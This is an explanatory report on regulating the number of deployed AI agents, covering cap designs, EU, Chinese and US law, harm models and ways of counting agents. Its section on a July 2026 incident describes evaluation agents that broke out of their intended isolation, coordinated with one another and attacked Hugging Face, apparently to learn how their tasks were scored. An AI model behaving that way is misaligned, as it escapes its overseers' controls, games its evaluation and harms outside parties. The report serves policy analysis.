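# Caps on the Number of AI Agents in Use

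## What a cap on AI agents would limit

A deployment volume cap limits how much autonomous AI is at work at a given time. It can restrict how many AI agents run at once, how much they do in an hour or a day, or how many customers may use them. It does not restrict how capable each agent is or how its developer trained it. The cap's practical effect depends on what counts as one agent.

### Agents, instances and the companies behind them

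An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as a web browser, program code or a payment system. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a new question after each answer, an agent keeps working on its task. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) adds that agents do this with only limited or intermittent human oversight. The paper describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine, choosing stock and setting prices to try to make a profit. Claude had lost money by the end of the month, partly by selling novelty metal cubes below cost.

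An AI agent consists of a model, instructions, tools and some memory of the job so far. The model is the trained network that produces the agent's text and decisions. Because a trained model is a set of numbers stored on a computer, its owner can use the same model for thousands of jobs at once, given enough chips. Each running copy of an agent, with its own task and working memory, is called an agent instance. One instance might book a train while another sorts invoices, and neither needs information about the other.

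Large numbers of instances are already common. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents ran in separate sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during a single episode at OpenAI in July 2026. *AI Agent Governance*, by the think tank IAPS, cites industry leaders who expect millions or even billions of agents across society.

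A customer may see one agent where there are several. Srinivasan (2026) describes an emerging architecture in which a primary agent receives the user's request, breaks it into subtasks and hands those to specialised agents, often from different companies. Even a small shop may use more than one agent. When Anthropic repeated the vending machine experiment, it added a second agent as "CEO". *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) discusses a related legal problem. Agents can copy themselves, split and merge, which makes it unclear which of them a court should treat as one actor. A regulator applying a cap would also have to decide which agents to count as one.

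Somebody also has to be responsible for staying under the cap. The developer is the company that trains the model. The deployer is the company or person that runs the agents, on its own servers or the developer's. One firm can be both, as Anthropic was with its vending machine, but often a retailer or a bank rents a model from a developer and runs agents on it. The European Union's AI Act has a third role in between, the system provider, which builds an application on somebody else's model. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the model's provider has more technical expertise, while the businesses downstream know what the agents are doing and which tools they use.

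With an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, the deployer may have no continuing link to the developer at all.

### Four kinds of cap

| Cap | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent cap | Agent instances running at the same time | At most 1,000 copies of a travel agent may run at any moment |
| Rate cap | Requests, tokens or actions per unit of time | A purchasing agent may place at most 20 orders an hour |
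| Access cap | Customers or organisations that may use the system | Only 50 hospitals may use a scheduling agent |
| Staged cap | Any of these quantities, with a ceiling that rises in steps | The ceiling goes from 1,000 instances to 5,000 after three months without a serious incident |

Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, and developers commonly bill by the token. A staged cap's gate is the condition that must hold before the cap rises, which here is the three months without a serious incident.

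These caps limit different things, so a firm can comply with one while increasing what another would limit. If a company capped at 1,000 concurrent instances switches to a model that finishes each job in half the time, it can do twice the work without exceeding the cap. An access cap of 50 hospitals doesn't limit how many agents each hospital runs. Under a rate cap on each agent, the deployer can still increase total work by starting more agents. To limit total work, a regulator would need either a rate cap on the whole fleet or a concurrent cap together with a limit on how much each instance does.

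The law can require a cap, or a company can set one itself. Companies already impose rate limits and restricted releases on their customers for their own reasons. The arithmetic is the same whether a cap is legally required or voluntary, but a company can lift its own limit at any time.

### Other limits on AI

AI policy discussions include several other limits that are easy to confuse with a volume cap. The best known is a threshold on training computation, the amount of arithmetic used to make a model. According to *Article 51*, as published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic). A model with such capabilities is classed as having systemic risk, and its provider has extra duties to assess and reduce that risk. The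 threshold doesn't restrict use, because training computation is measured when the model is made and is the same whether the model later runs once or in a million copies.

European law counts users in one place. The Commission can classify a model as having systemic risk even if it falls below the computation threshold, and the criteria in Annex XIII, as reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the number of registered end-users. The annex also presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. This is the closest the AI Act comes to treating volume as a danger in itself. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has developed a way to measure such "reach", reasoning that some risks, including bias, matter once a model is widely used, even if its abilities are unremarkable. A provider that passes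 the 10,000 figure may come under closer supervision, but it can keep signing up business customers.

A different approach is to limit what each agent can do or how independently it acts. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose that regulators measure agency separately from intelligence, along three dimensions. (LLMs are large language models, which underlie most current agents.) Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps to its preferences and ways of deciding across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions without going back to a human. Goal persistence is how doggedly it pursues an aim after its first attempts fail.

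The measuring would happen inside the model. As a language model works, it passes long lists of numbers, its activations, from one layer to the next. A "reader" probe, which is a simple statistical classifier, would estimate from those numbers how much of, say, goal persistence is present. The operator sets a slider to a target between −1 and 1. A controller then adjusts the activations *h* at selected layers by adding a multiple *α* of a direction *v* that a second probe has linked to persistence:

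*h* ← *h* + *αv*

It changes *α* until the reader's score reaches the target. An *α* of size 1 shifts the reader's output by one standard deviation on a fixed set of test cases, so a given setting should mean roughly the same thing on different models.

Boddy and Joseph argue that lawmakers could use such a dial to set different limits for different sectors. An agent in critical infrastructure might have low rigidity and low independence but high persistence, for reliability. Insurers could charge more for agents with more agency. A hard ceiling would apply to all agents, and further development or deployment beyond it would be illegal. Boddy and Joseph compare this ceiling to emission standards and thresholds for nuclear material.

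This approach is still a proposal, and Boddy and Joseph say it needs empirical validation. It adapts earlier research that used probes to find and change a model's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The idea that agency will be as easy to locate is a hypothesis.

Even if the sliders worked perfectly, they would limit the agency of each copy, not the number of copies. A company could run ten million agents as long as each stayed below the ceiling. Under a concurrent cap of 1,000, it would have to switch off nearly all of them, but the 1,000 it kept could be highly agentic. An inspector would need access to a model's activations to check its agency, but would need only reliable records of what is running to count instances. A regulator could combine the two limits by allowing larger fleets of agents with less agency.

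China's May 2026 guidelines on agents include a less technical limit on autonomy. As translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the guidelines call for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, decisions an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and decisions it may make alone. This limit, too, applies to each agent, however many there are.

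A cap on the number of agents differs from a pause in AI development. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported in September on an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued for a pause so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea. A pause would delay new models, but those already released could keep spreading through the economy, in as many copies as customers would pay for. A volume cap would let laboratories train any model they liked and limit only how many copies were put to work.

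### The law as of December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, no known law in the European Union, China or the United States limits the number of AI agents. One may still exist, since a local ordinance or a rule for a single industry could easily be missed.

The existing power closest to a cap on AI agents belongs to the European Commission. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for such models since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules* (2026) mentions AI agents among the products that run on them. According to the AI Act Service Desk's answers to common questions, the Office plans to use technical dialogue with providers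 first, and to keep restrictions, recalls and fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for cases where dialogue is not enough.

Article 93 mentions no number, so it is unclear whether the Commission could use it to set one. The word "restrict" is broad, and seems to cover a limit on how many customers may have a model fairly well. Applying it to how many copies those customers run is more of a stretch. A cap is more likely to come from a provider's own commitments. If a provider offers commitments during a formal dialogue about a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* likens this procedure to settlements in EU competition law. A developer under pressure could offer to keep its agents below some number, which would then become binding. This is a reading of the text, and no precedent supports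 it.

The power applies only to providers of models, so a cap imposed under it would not cover a deployer that runs 50,000 agents on somebody else's model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can answer a restriction by saying it has shut down one model and now uses another. Lawyers also disagree about whether the power extends to models still in testing and not yet on the market, even when those models have affected real systems.

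Gardhouse and colleagues attribute the Act's limited attention to quantity to its basis in product safety law. In their account, its drafters assumed that a model or system is a bounded product whose risks stay fairly stable after release. Inspectors can examine such a product before it goes on sale, so the number sold matters less. The voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies the Act leaves a little more room for caps. Providers that sign it undertake to restrict deployment, or refrain from it, where they find the risks unacceptable, and they may choose staged deployment as a safeguard. A provider could therefore adopt a staged cap under the Code and choose its level.

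In China, three government bodies led by the Cyberspace Administration issued the May guidelines, which Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents as a way to foster the "orderly growth" of agents. In sensitive sectors, the authorities are to decide where companies may use agents and to apply filing requirements, testing and recalls. For entertainment and office work, the guidelines rely mostly on self-assessment and industry self-regulation. The governance provisions set no maximum number of agents. However, Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts see quotas on computing power and ceilings on credit as readily available ways to restrain agents that get out of control, so the idea of a quantity limit is familiar there.

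Bills in the US Congress would use measures other than a cap, including a federal registry of trusted agents (CBS News, *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*) and national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents (IANS, *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, 2026).

### A web agent under a cap of 1,000

There is no real cap to examine, so this section uses a hypothetical one. It applies to a web agent that books and buys things for its users, such as train tickets, restaurant tables or a replacement kettle. Making appointments and purchases is among the most common uses of agents, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. Each instance of the agent works alone and completes 100 tasks a day. A task is one errand, from the user's request to the finished booking or purchase. The agent starts under a concurrent cap of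 1,000 instances.

Suppose also that society will tolerate one serious harm per million tasks. A serious harm here means something like the loss of a user's savings to a fraudulent seller, which is far worse than a wrong seat or a late parcel. All of these figures are assumptions, chosen because they are round, not estimates of how real agents perform.

If *N* is the number of instances, *k* the tasks that each completes in a day and *p* the chance that a task ends in serious harm, the expected number of serious harms a day is

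*N* × *k* × *p*

At the cap, 1,000 agents doing 100 tasks each complete 100,000 tasks a day, or a million every ten days. If the agents just meet society's safety standard of one serious harm per million tasks, they cause one every ten days on average, or 36 or 37 a year. If they are ten times as dangerous, they cause about one a day. Without the cap, a fleet of 100,000 of these more dangerous agents would cause about 100 a day.

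The cap changes only *N*. It reduces how many people a bad agent hurts before anyone notices, but it doesn't make any single booking safer. The formula also keeps *p* the same however many agents are in use. That is reasonable when the harm is one botched purchase, but much less so when a thousand agents try to buy the same tickets in the same minute.

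## Which harms grow with the number of agents

Harm can grow with the number of agents in four ways. Agents can make mistakes independently of one another, overload a system they share, fail together because they share a fault, or start acting because other agents have. A cap works best against overload. It reduces independent mistakes only as much as it reduces useful work. When agents share a fault, a cap limits the damage but barely changes how often the fault occurs. When agents follow one another, the cap's effect depends on whether they react to the number of other agents that have acted or to the proportion that have.

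### Independent errors

Suppose *N* agents are at work, each has a chance *p* of committing a harmful act on a given day, and such an act costs *h* on average. The expected cost per day is

*N* × *p* × *h*

The hypothetical web agent does 100 tasks a day and causes one serious harm per million tasks, so *p*, its chance of causing a serious harm on a given day, is about 1 in 10,000. If a serious harm costs $20,000, the expected harm is $2,000 a day for a fleet of 1,000 agents and $200,000 a day for a fleet of 100,000.

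Halving the fleet halves this figure, but it also halves the number of bookings. Customers who lose their agent may book for themselves, and some of them will fall for fraudulent sellers too. If a regulator knew *p* and found it acceptable, independent errors would give it little reason for a cap, and if it found *p* unacceptable, it would do better to withdraw the agent than to allow 1,000 of them. The case for a cap is strongest while nobody knows *p*, because a small fleet does less harm while *p* is being measured.

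The harm an agent can do also depends on what it can reach. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt a formula that banks use to estimate expected losses on loans, which multiplies the chance of default by the amount owed and the share of it that would be lost. Their version multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius". A purchasing agent with a $200 spending limit has a much smaller blast radius than one with access to a company's bank account.

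### Congestion

A shared system may easily handle a growing number of agents until it nears capacity, then slow down sharply. Suppose a booking site can answer 1,000 requests a second and each agent sends one a second on average. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with requests arriving at random, the average time to get an answer is 1/(*μ* − *λ*), where *μ* is the site's capacity and *λ* is the request rate.

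With 500 agents, an answer takes two thousandths of a second. With 900 it takes a hundredth of a second, which nobody would notice, but with 999 it takes a full second, so the last 99 agents make the site a hundred times slower. At 1,000 agents or more, the queue keeps growing. Agents that resend a request when they get no answer add to the load when the site is already falling behind.

According to Greenblatt, the volume of agent activity at OpenAI caused an outage in an internal software repository on 4 July 2026. People can also be overloaded, as when a conference receives more papers than its reviewers can read.

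A cap suits this problem well. If it keeps the load somewhat below capacity, it prevents nearly all the harm and loses only the work of the last few agents. But the cap has to fit the system at risk, because a national cap of a million agents wouldn't protect a restaurant's website that 300 of them could overwhelm. A cap on the rate of requests also fits better than a limit on the number of agents running, since the load consists of requests.

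### Correlated failure

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that several agents that share a model can fail simultaneously on the same inputs, which undermines the common practice of using a second agent as a backup. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), agents from different firms may converge on similar strategies even if the firms don't cooperate, because their models and training data overlap. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that many businesses' risks can shift at once when a developer withdraws a widely used model.

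To see what this does to a fleet, give each agent a score of 1 if it fails on a given day and 0 if it doesn't. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the scores of any two agents:

*ρ* = [P(both fail) − *p*²] / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

If *ρ* is 0, one agent's failure gives no information about another's. If it is 1, the agents always fail together. The expected number of failures is *Np* in either case. What changes is the variance, which measures how widely the daily number of failures spreads around that average:

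Var = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

The formula adds a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) for each of the *N* agents and a covariance of *ρp*(1 − *p*) for each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs of agents. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of *N*, so a small correlation matters a great deal in a large fleet. The table assumes that each agent has a 1% chance of failing on a given day.

| Agents | *ρ* | Expected failures | Variance | Standard deviation |
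|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 9.9 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 108.8 | 10.4 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 990 | 31 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | about 991,000 | 995 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between agents' failures makes the number of failures much more variable in a large fleet. If each agent has a 1% chance of having failed, this correlation raises the chance to about 2% when a particular other agent has failed. For 1,000 agents, it makes the variance in the number of failures eleven times as large. In a fleet of 100,000 agents, the typical daily swing is 3% of the average if the agents are independent, but about as large as the average itself with the correlation. A trial of correlated agents also provides less information, because it yields fewer independent observations.

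Two fleets can have the same variance in daily failures but very different worst days. Suppose agents fail independently, with a chance of 0.99%, on ordinary days, but on one day in 10,000 a faulty update makes all of them fail. That also gives a *ρ* of about 0.01, but so could a long series of days that are each slightly worse or better than usual. A cap determines whether the faulty update makes 1,000 or 100,000 agents fail, but it doesn't change how often this happens, which is about once in 27 years.

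Nagaraj and Lee prove a related result about the average harm per agent. They use expected shortfall, the mean of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. Suppose a shared fault has a 1% chance of occurring in a given period and costs $1,000 per agent. Its expected cost is $10 per agent, but its average cost over the worst 5% of periods is $1,000 × 0.01/0.05, or $200 per agent. Adding agents never lowers that figure. A cap would still reduce the total cost, since fewer agents would each incur the $200.

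Their result for irreversible harm is less favourable to caps, because the minimum risk of such harm in their model doesn't depend on the size of the fleet. Only two measures lower it: prevention, which removes an agent's ability to commit the act, and segmentation, which divides the fleet so that fewer agents are exposed to the same fault. This result assumes that nobody can intercept the act in time, and it applies to the part of the risk that comes from a shared cause. If agents err independently, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster rises from about 0.1% with 1,000 agents to about 63% with a million.

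### How correlated are real models?

Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers for illustration, and call measuring the real ones the central open problem. An experiment with trading decisions gives some idea of the size of the correlation. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 market scenarios. They removed the part of each model's orders that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared what remained across models. If *σ*² is the variance of one model's remaining behaviour, the variance of the average over *N* models is

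(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*²

This is the earlier formula divided by *N*², with *σ*² in place of *p*(1 − *p*). The first term shrinks as *N* grows, but the second does not. Ross and colleagues put the second term at 0.010, compared with a variance of 0.021 for a single model, so even infinitely many models would remove only about half of the variance.

More capable models were also more correlated, and coming from the same company made no significant difference. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, but also found more agreement between models with shared characteristics. Using agents from several developers may therefore help less than one would hope. Neither finding gives the *ρ* for rare, serious harms, which could be much lower or higher than the correlation between trading decisions.

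Correlation can also do good. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which language models gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. When the models had accurate information, the price followed the asset's true value more closely as their share grew. When every model received the same false commentary, which claimed that the displayed value was 25–30% too high, pricing errors in a market of only language models reached five to seven times those in a market of random traders. A limit on the models' share would have made prices less accurate in the first case and more accurate in the second. The simulation covered one asset and varied the models' share of the traders. Ross and colleagues say the effect of population size still needs testing.

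### Collective behaviour

The cases so far assume that no agent reacts to another. Once agents exchange messages or use each other's output, a failure can spread. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the spread depends on the branching ratio, which is the average number of further agents that each compromised agent compromises. Outbreaks die out if the ratio is below 1, but can take over a large part of the fleet if it is above 1. In a simple branching process, the average outbreak reaches 2 agents when the ratio is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9.

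An agent can compromise another through shared tools or persuade it to do something harmful. Under conditions that Nagaraj and Lee spell out, the ratios for these two channels add together. Two channels with a ratio of 0.6 each look safe separately, but their sum is 1.2, which is enough for an outbreak to take off. A cap lowers the ratio only if it reduces the number of others each agent deals with. If every agent talks to five others whatever the fleet's size, a cap limits how many agents an outbreak can reach but not whether it takes off.

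Sociologists and economists have another model for behaviour that spreads, in which each member of a group acts once enough others have. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. His example is a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the crowd is almost identical, but only the first person riots because nobody else's threshold is reached.

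In general, if *F*(*x*) is the share of the crowd with a threshold of *x* or less, and *r*(*t*) is the share taking part at time *t*, then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]

The process stops when the share taking part no longer changes.

Kuran (1989) used thresholds in *Sparks and prairie fires* to explain why revolutions take almost everyone by surprise. People who dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak, so a government can seem secure when most of its subjects want it gone. In one of his examples, support for the opposition falls to zero if people expect it to be below 20%, and climbs to 100% if they expect it to be higher. In September 1977, 16 months before the end of the Iranian monarchy, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. If AI agents had thresholds like these, a long quiet period would be weak evidence that they were safe.

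If agents join in some misbehaviour once enough others have, a cap's effect would depend on whether that threshold is absolute (a fixed number of agents) or relative (a share of the fleet), a distinction made in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020). Suppose a fleet is capped at 150 agents. If most agents join only after 200 others have, they never will. If they join after 20% of the fleet has, the cap only lowers the number needed to 30.

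Group size can matter even when thresholds are relative. Macy and Evtushenko simulated groups whose members sometimes acted at random, whatever their threshold. In groups of 10 the outcome stayed hard to predict, but the behaviour spread to everyone within 25 steps in groups of 100 and within 10 steps in groups of 1,000. A smaller fleet might therefore give its operator more time to react. However, these are models of people, and it isn't known whether AI agents have stable thresholds.

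### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The best-documented case of agents joining one another is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and intended each to work in isolation. Greenblatt investigated the attack with two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. On 11 July, participation rose from about 20% to over 90% of the 533 agents the investigators counted for this phase. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how OpenAI scored their tasks.

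The investigators believe the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, probably because something outside the group shut them down, and activity fell sharply. The drop in numbers may not fully explain this, since the group had also found little of use by then. The investigators warn that the AI agents they relied on heavily to read the records often made mistakes.

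A cap of 1,000 might not have prevented the attack. More than 50 agents were in contact within a few hours of the first message, and single agents made several of the key discoveries. Properly isolating the agents would have addressed the problem more directly.

A later analysis, posted online, treated the incident as a threshold cascade. It used two data points from the investigation: about 20% participation at 06:00 on 11 July and over 90% ten hours later. In a simulated population, the same climb took about 20 minutes when all members had the same threshold and about 13 hours when thresholds varied widely. The analysis concluded that the agents probably didn't all have the same threshold, even though most of them ran on one model. If so, someone watching the participation rate would have had hours to intervene.

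The author calls the work exploratory and gives several reasons for caution. Two data points can't show the shape of the curve. The simulation runs in rounds, which the author converted to seven minutes each to make the results easier to interpret, but real agents act continuously. The definition of "widely varying" was rather arbitrary. There is also no evidence that the agents could see how many others had joined, which a threshold model requires. They may have joined because they generally tended to help other agents, or because they couldn't have attacked before they pooled their work. The second possibility would explain the ten hours without thresholds, because more agents would have joined as new discoveries gave them something to do.

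### One strong agent against a million weak ones

The main objection to a volume cap is that it limits the number of agents rather than the harm they are expected to cause. A million weak agents, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing $100 of damage, cause $100 of expected harm in total. A single agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 billion of damage causes $1 million of expected harm, and any cap above zero would allow it.

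Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, makes a point that supports this objection in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. She calls concentrating on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for holes if their motivations stay the same. A cap of 1,000 agents has a similar weakness, because those agents could do more harm as each becomes more capable.

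Defenders of caps can reply that a regulator could set a different limit for each class of agent, based on the agents' capabilities and permissions (what they may access and do). The regulator might allow any number of agents that only search for information, 100,000 that can spend up to $50 per purchase, and 100 that can move a company's money. Expected harm is then the sum of *N* × *p* × *h* over the classes, and the regulator keeps *N* lowest where *p* × *h* is highest.

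This answers much of the objection, but it makes the cap harder to run. Someone has to judge what each model can do, and judge again whenever a developer improves the model. The classes must also account for weak agents that achieve more together, as those in the July incident did. And if one act by one agent could be catastrophic and irreversible, the only cap that removes the risk is zero, which amounts to a ban on giving agents permission to do it.

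## Whether to count agents, tokens, actions or customers

A regulator that sets a limit for each class of agent still has to choose what to count. The number of running agents is hard to measure, and a limit on it is easy to get around. For harm from individual mistakes, consequential actions such as payments are a better unit, because making agents faster or splitting them up doesn't increase the number of payments a deployer is allowed to make.

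### Why agents are harder to count than cars

Agents are harder to count than cars, which have number plates and last for years. An agent instance may last a few seconds. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes a typical agent session as launching bursts of short-lived sub-agents, each with a fresh context (the text the model works from), so an inspector might count one agent and then six a second later.

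Six may not be the right answer either. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) treats a hand-off to another agent as a single step in the first agent's work, though the second agent may take many steps to complete it. On that view, there is one job however many instances work on it. Several instances that read and write the same memory could also count as one agent.

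Deployers can merge agents as well as split them. Suppose a booking agent works for one minute in every ten and waits for web pages the rest of the time. One process could then handle ten errands in rotation, doing the work of ten agents while counting as one.

A legal definition would also have to specify when an agent counts as running. An agent that waits two days for its user's reply uses almost no computing power, but it can resume at any moment. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) defines an agent as one continuously running session of a model. This definition suits the paper's purpose, which was to estimate how many agents a data centre could serve. A cap would need further rules about waiting, sub-agents and minimum duration, and deployers would design around them. For example, if the law ignored instances that last less than a minute, some deployers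 would end theirs just before the minute was up.

### Six possible units

| Unit | What the meter counts | Who can see it | Harm it tracks best | How a deployer could work around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | Entries in a register | The registrar or platform | None directly, but it helps to trace who is responsible | Run many jobs under one registration |
| Concurrent instances | Copies running at one moment | The deployer and, in part, whoever hosts the agents | Correlated failure and spread between agents | Faster agents, uncounted sub-agents, merged processes |
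| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes | The company that serves the model | Overload of that company's systems | Models that need fewer tokens per job |
| Computing capacity | Chips or electricity available for agents | Data centre owners and cloud providers | None closely; it limits total activity | More efficient models and chips |
| Consequential actions | Payments, messages, code changes | The bank, email service or code host involved | Independent errors | Larger actions, or kinds the rule leaves out |
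| Customers | People or organisations with access | The seller | Exposure of many organisations to one faulty product | More agents per customer, or resale |

Tokens are the easiest of the four units to meter today. Ansari (2026) found in *Beyond Training* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud service all report the tokens used in each request, identify the account that sent it, and can set quotas. Ansari also lists twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems in use, but none counts running agents, and requests from one account could come from a single agent or several.

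A token cap has to specify which tokens it counts. At every turn of a session, the model takes in the whole conversation so far, most of it from a cache of stored results. If a session has 100 turns and each adds 1,000 tokens, the model takes in about 5 million tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. This session would therefore use up a cap on all input about fifty times as fast as an equal cap on new input.

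Tokens are also a poor guide to harm. One agent might write a twenty-page comparison of kettles and buy nothing, while another transfers $10,000 in a few dozen tokens. A token cap would penalise the first agent more. It would also encourage developers to shorten their models' written reasoning, leaving overseers less to inspect.

Chips are physical objects, so they are easier to count than agents, but the amount of agent work they can do keeps changing. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so each unit of computing could support about 1.8 times as much agent work by the end of the year. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI systems, found a large jump between two generations of Nvidia chips in the number of agents a megawatt of electricity can serve. A limit on spending would loosen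 even faster, because the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or roughly thirteenfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

Of the six units, consequential actions are the closest to the harm, and someone other than the deployer usually has a record of them. A bank knows how many payments it has processed, though it may not know which ones an agent made. The main weakness is that harm can come from a combination of actions. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a database and then emails someone outside the company. Each step may be harmless alone, but together they may leak confidential data. A cap on emails would allow the leak if any of the quota remained.

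### The web agent under two different caps

Under its cap of 1,000 instances, the hypothetical web agent completes 100,000 tasks a day, 100 per instance. If a new model makes each agent ten times faster, the same 1,000 instances complete 1 million tasks. Suppose instead that the agents keep their old speed, but each starts five sub-agents that the rule doesn't count. If each sub-agent does as much as its parent, the daily total is

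1,000 × 6 × 100 = 600,000 tasks

With both changes, the fleet completes 6 million tasks a day. At one serious harm per million tasks, the expected number of serious harms rises from one every ten days to six a day, even though the deployer stays within its cap.

Counting the sub-agents would remove part of this increase. The deployer could then run 166 agents with five sub-agents each, or 996 instances, which would complete just under 100,000 tasks at the old speed. The cap would still not limit speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that a leading company could run about a million copies of its AI at 50 times human thinking speed. Those copies would do as much thinking as 50 million copies at human speed, so the number of copies alone is a poor measure of how much work they do.

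Now suppose the regulator caps purchases at 100,000 a day, and every task ends in one purchase. The total stays at 100,000 however the deployer arranges its agents. It could use 1,000 agents at the old speed, or 17 of the faster ones with five sub-agents each. The expected number of serious harms stays at one every ten days, provided the risk per purchase doesn't change.

That risk might well change, because a deployer with a limited number of purchases has a reason to make expensive ones. If the average purchase rose from $40 to $400, the same number of purchases would put ten times as much money at risk. Agents could also combine several items in one order. Adding a limit on total value, perhaps $4 million a day, would deal with both problems.

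A daily limit would also let the enlarged fleet make all 100,000 purchases in 24 minutes, which might overwhelm a ticket site, so the rule would need an hourly limit too. Neither limit would cover searches, and an agent might check a price a thousand times before buying. An agent could also fill the basket and leave the user to click "buy", which might take the purchase out of the count. This would be an improvement if users checked the basket and noticed a suspicious seller, but many would probably buy without checking.

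### Estimates of the agent population

There seems to be no public count of the agents now running. The *2025 AI Agent Index* describes 30 agent products, using public information and correspondence with developers, but does not count how many copies of each are running. It reports that inconsistent documentation makes even describing the products difficult.

In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that a company like OpenAI had enough hardware to run about 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks AI could then do. The 90% confidence interval ran from 400,000 to about 300 million.

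Epoch AI used OpenAI's computing capacity and usage figures to estimate that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. To convert that into a number of human workers, it had to decide how many tokens make up a day of human work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which implies about 80 million workers. But on a set of software tasks, GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. A regulator converting a token cap into a number of agents would have the same difficulty choosing a conversion rate.

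Li and Bye's estimate of October 2026 starts from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027, worked out how many processors those shipments would allow, and multiplied by the number of agents each processor could serve at once. Epoch AI gives the result as 33 to 171 million concurrent agents running on frontier models. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, similar hardware could run about 1.9 billion. Under a cap on computing capacity, the number of agents could therefore vary more than tenfold depending on which model deployers chose.

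These figures describe capacity rather than the number of agents in use. Data centres may open late, and Li and Bye say demand may not grow fast enough to use all the chips.

### The Moltbook count

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents that launched in January 2026. Within days it was advertising 1.5 million registered agents. The security firm Wiz then found that the site's database was open to anyone on the internet. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that it listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Registration had no rate limit, so a simple program could have signed up millions of agents. The site also could not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

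Even 17,000 may overstate the number of people. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) identified 18,651 owner accounts, each linked to an account on the social network X. About 31% of those X accounts had no followers, which suggests that people had created them just for Moltbook. Of the first 22,020 agents, 31% belonged to groups of agents with nearly identical names, and the largest group had 167 members.

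De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, followed the site until 6 October 2026. Their figures and Wiz's give very different pictures of its size:

| What one might count on Moltbook | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered agents, early 2026 | 1.5 million |
| Agents that had posted or commented by October | 184,909 |
| Agents active in the busiest week | About 124,000 |
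| Agents active in a week by October | Less than a tenth of that peak |
| Human owners, early 2026 | About 17,000 |
| Posts and comments by October | 23.8 million |

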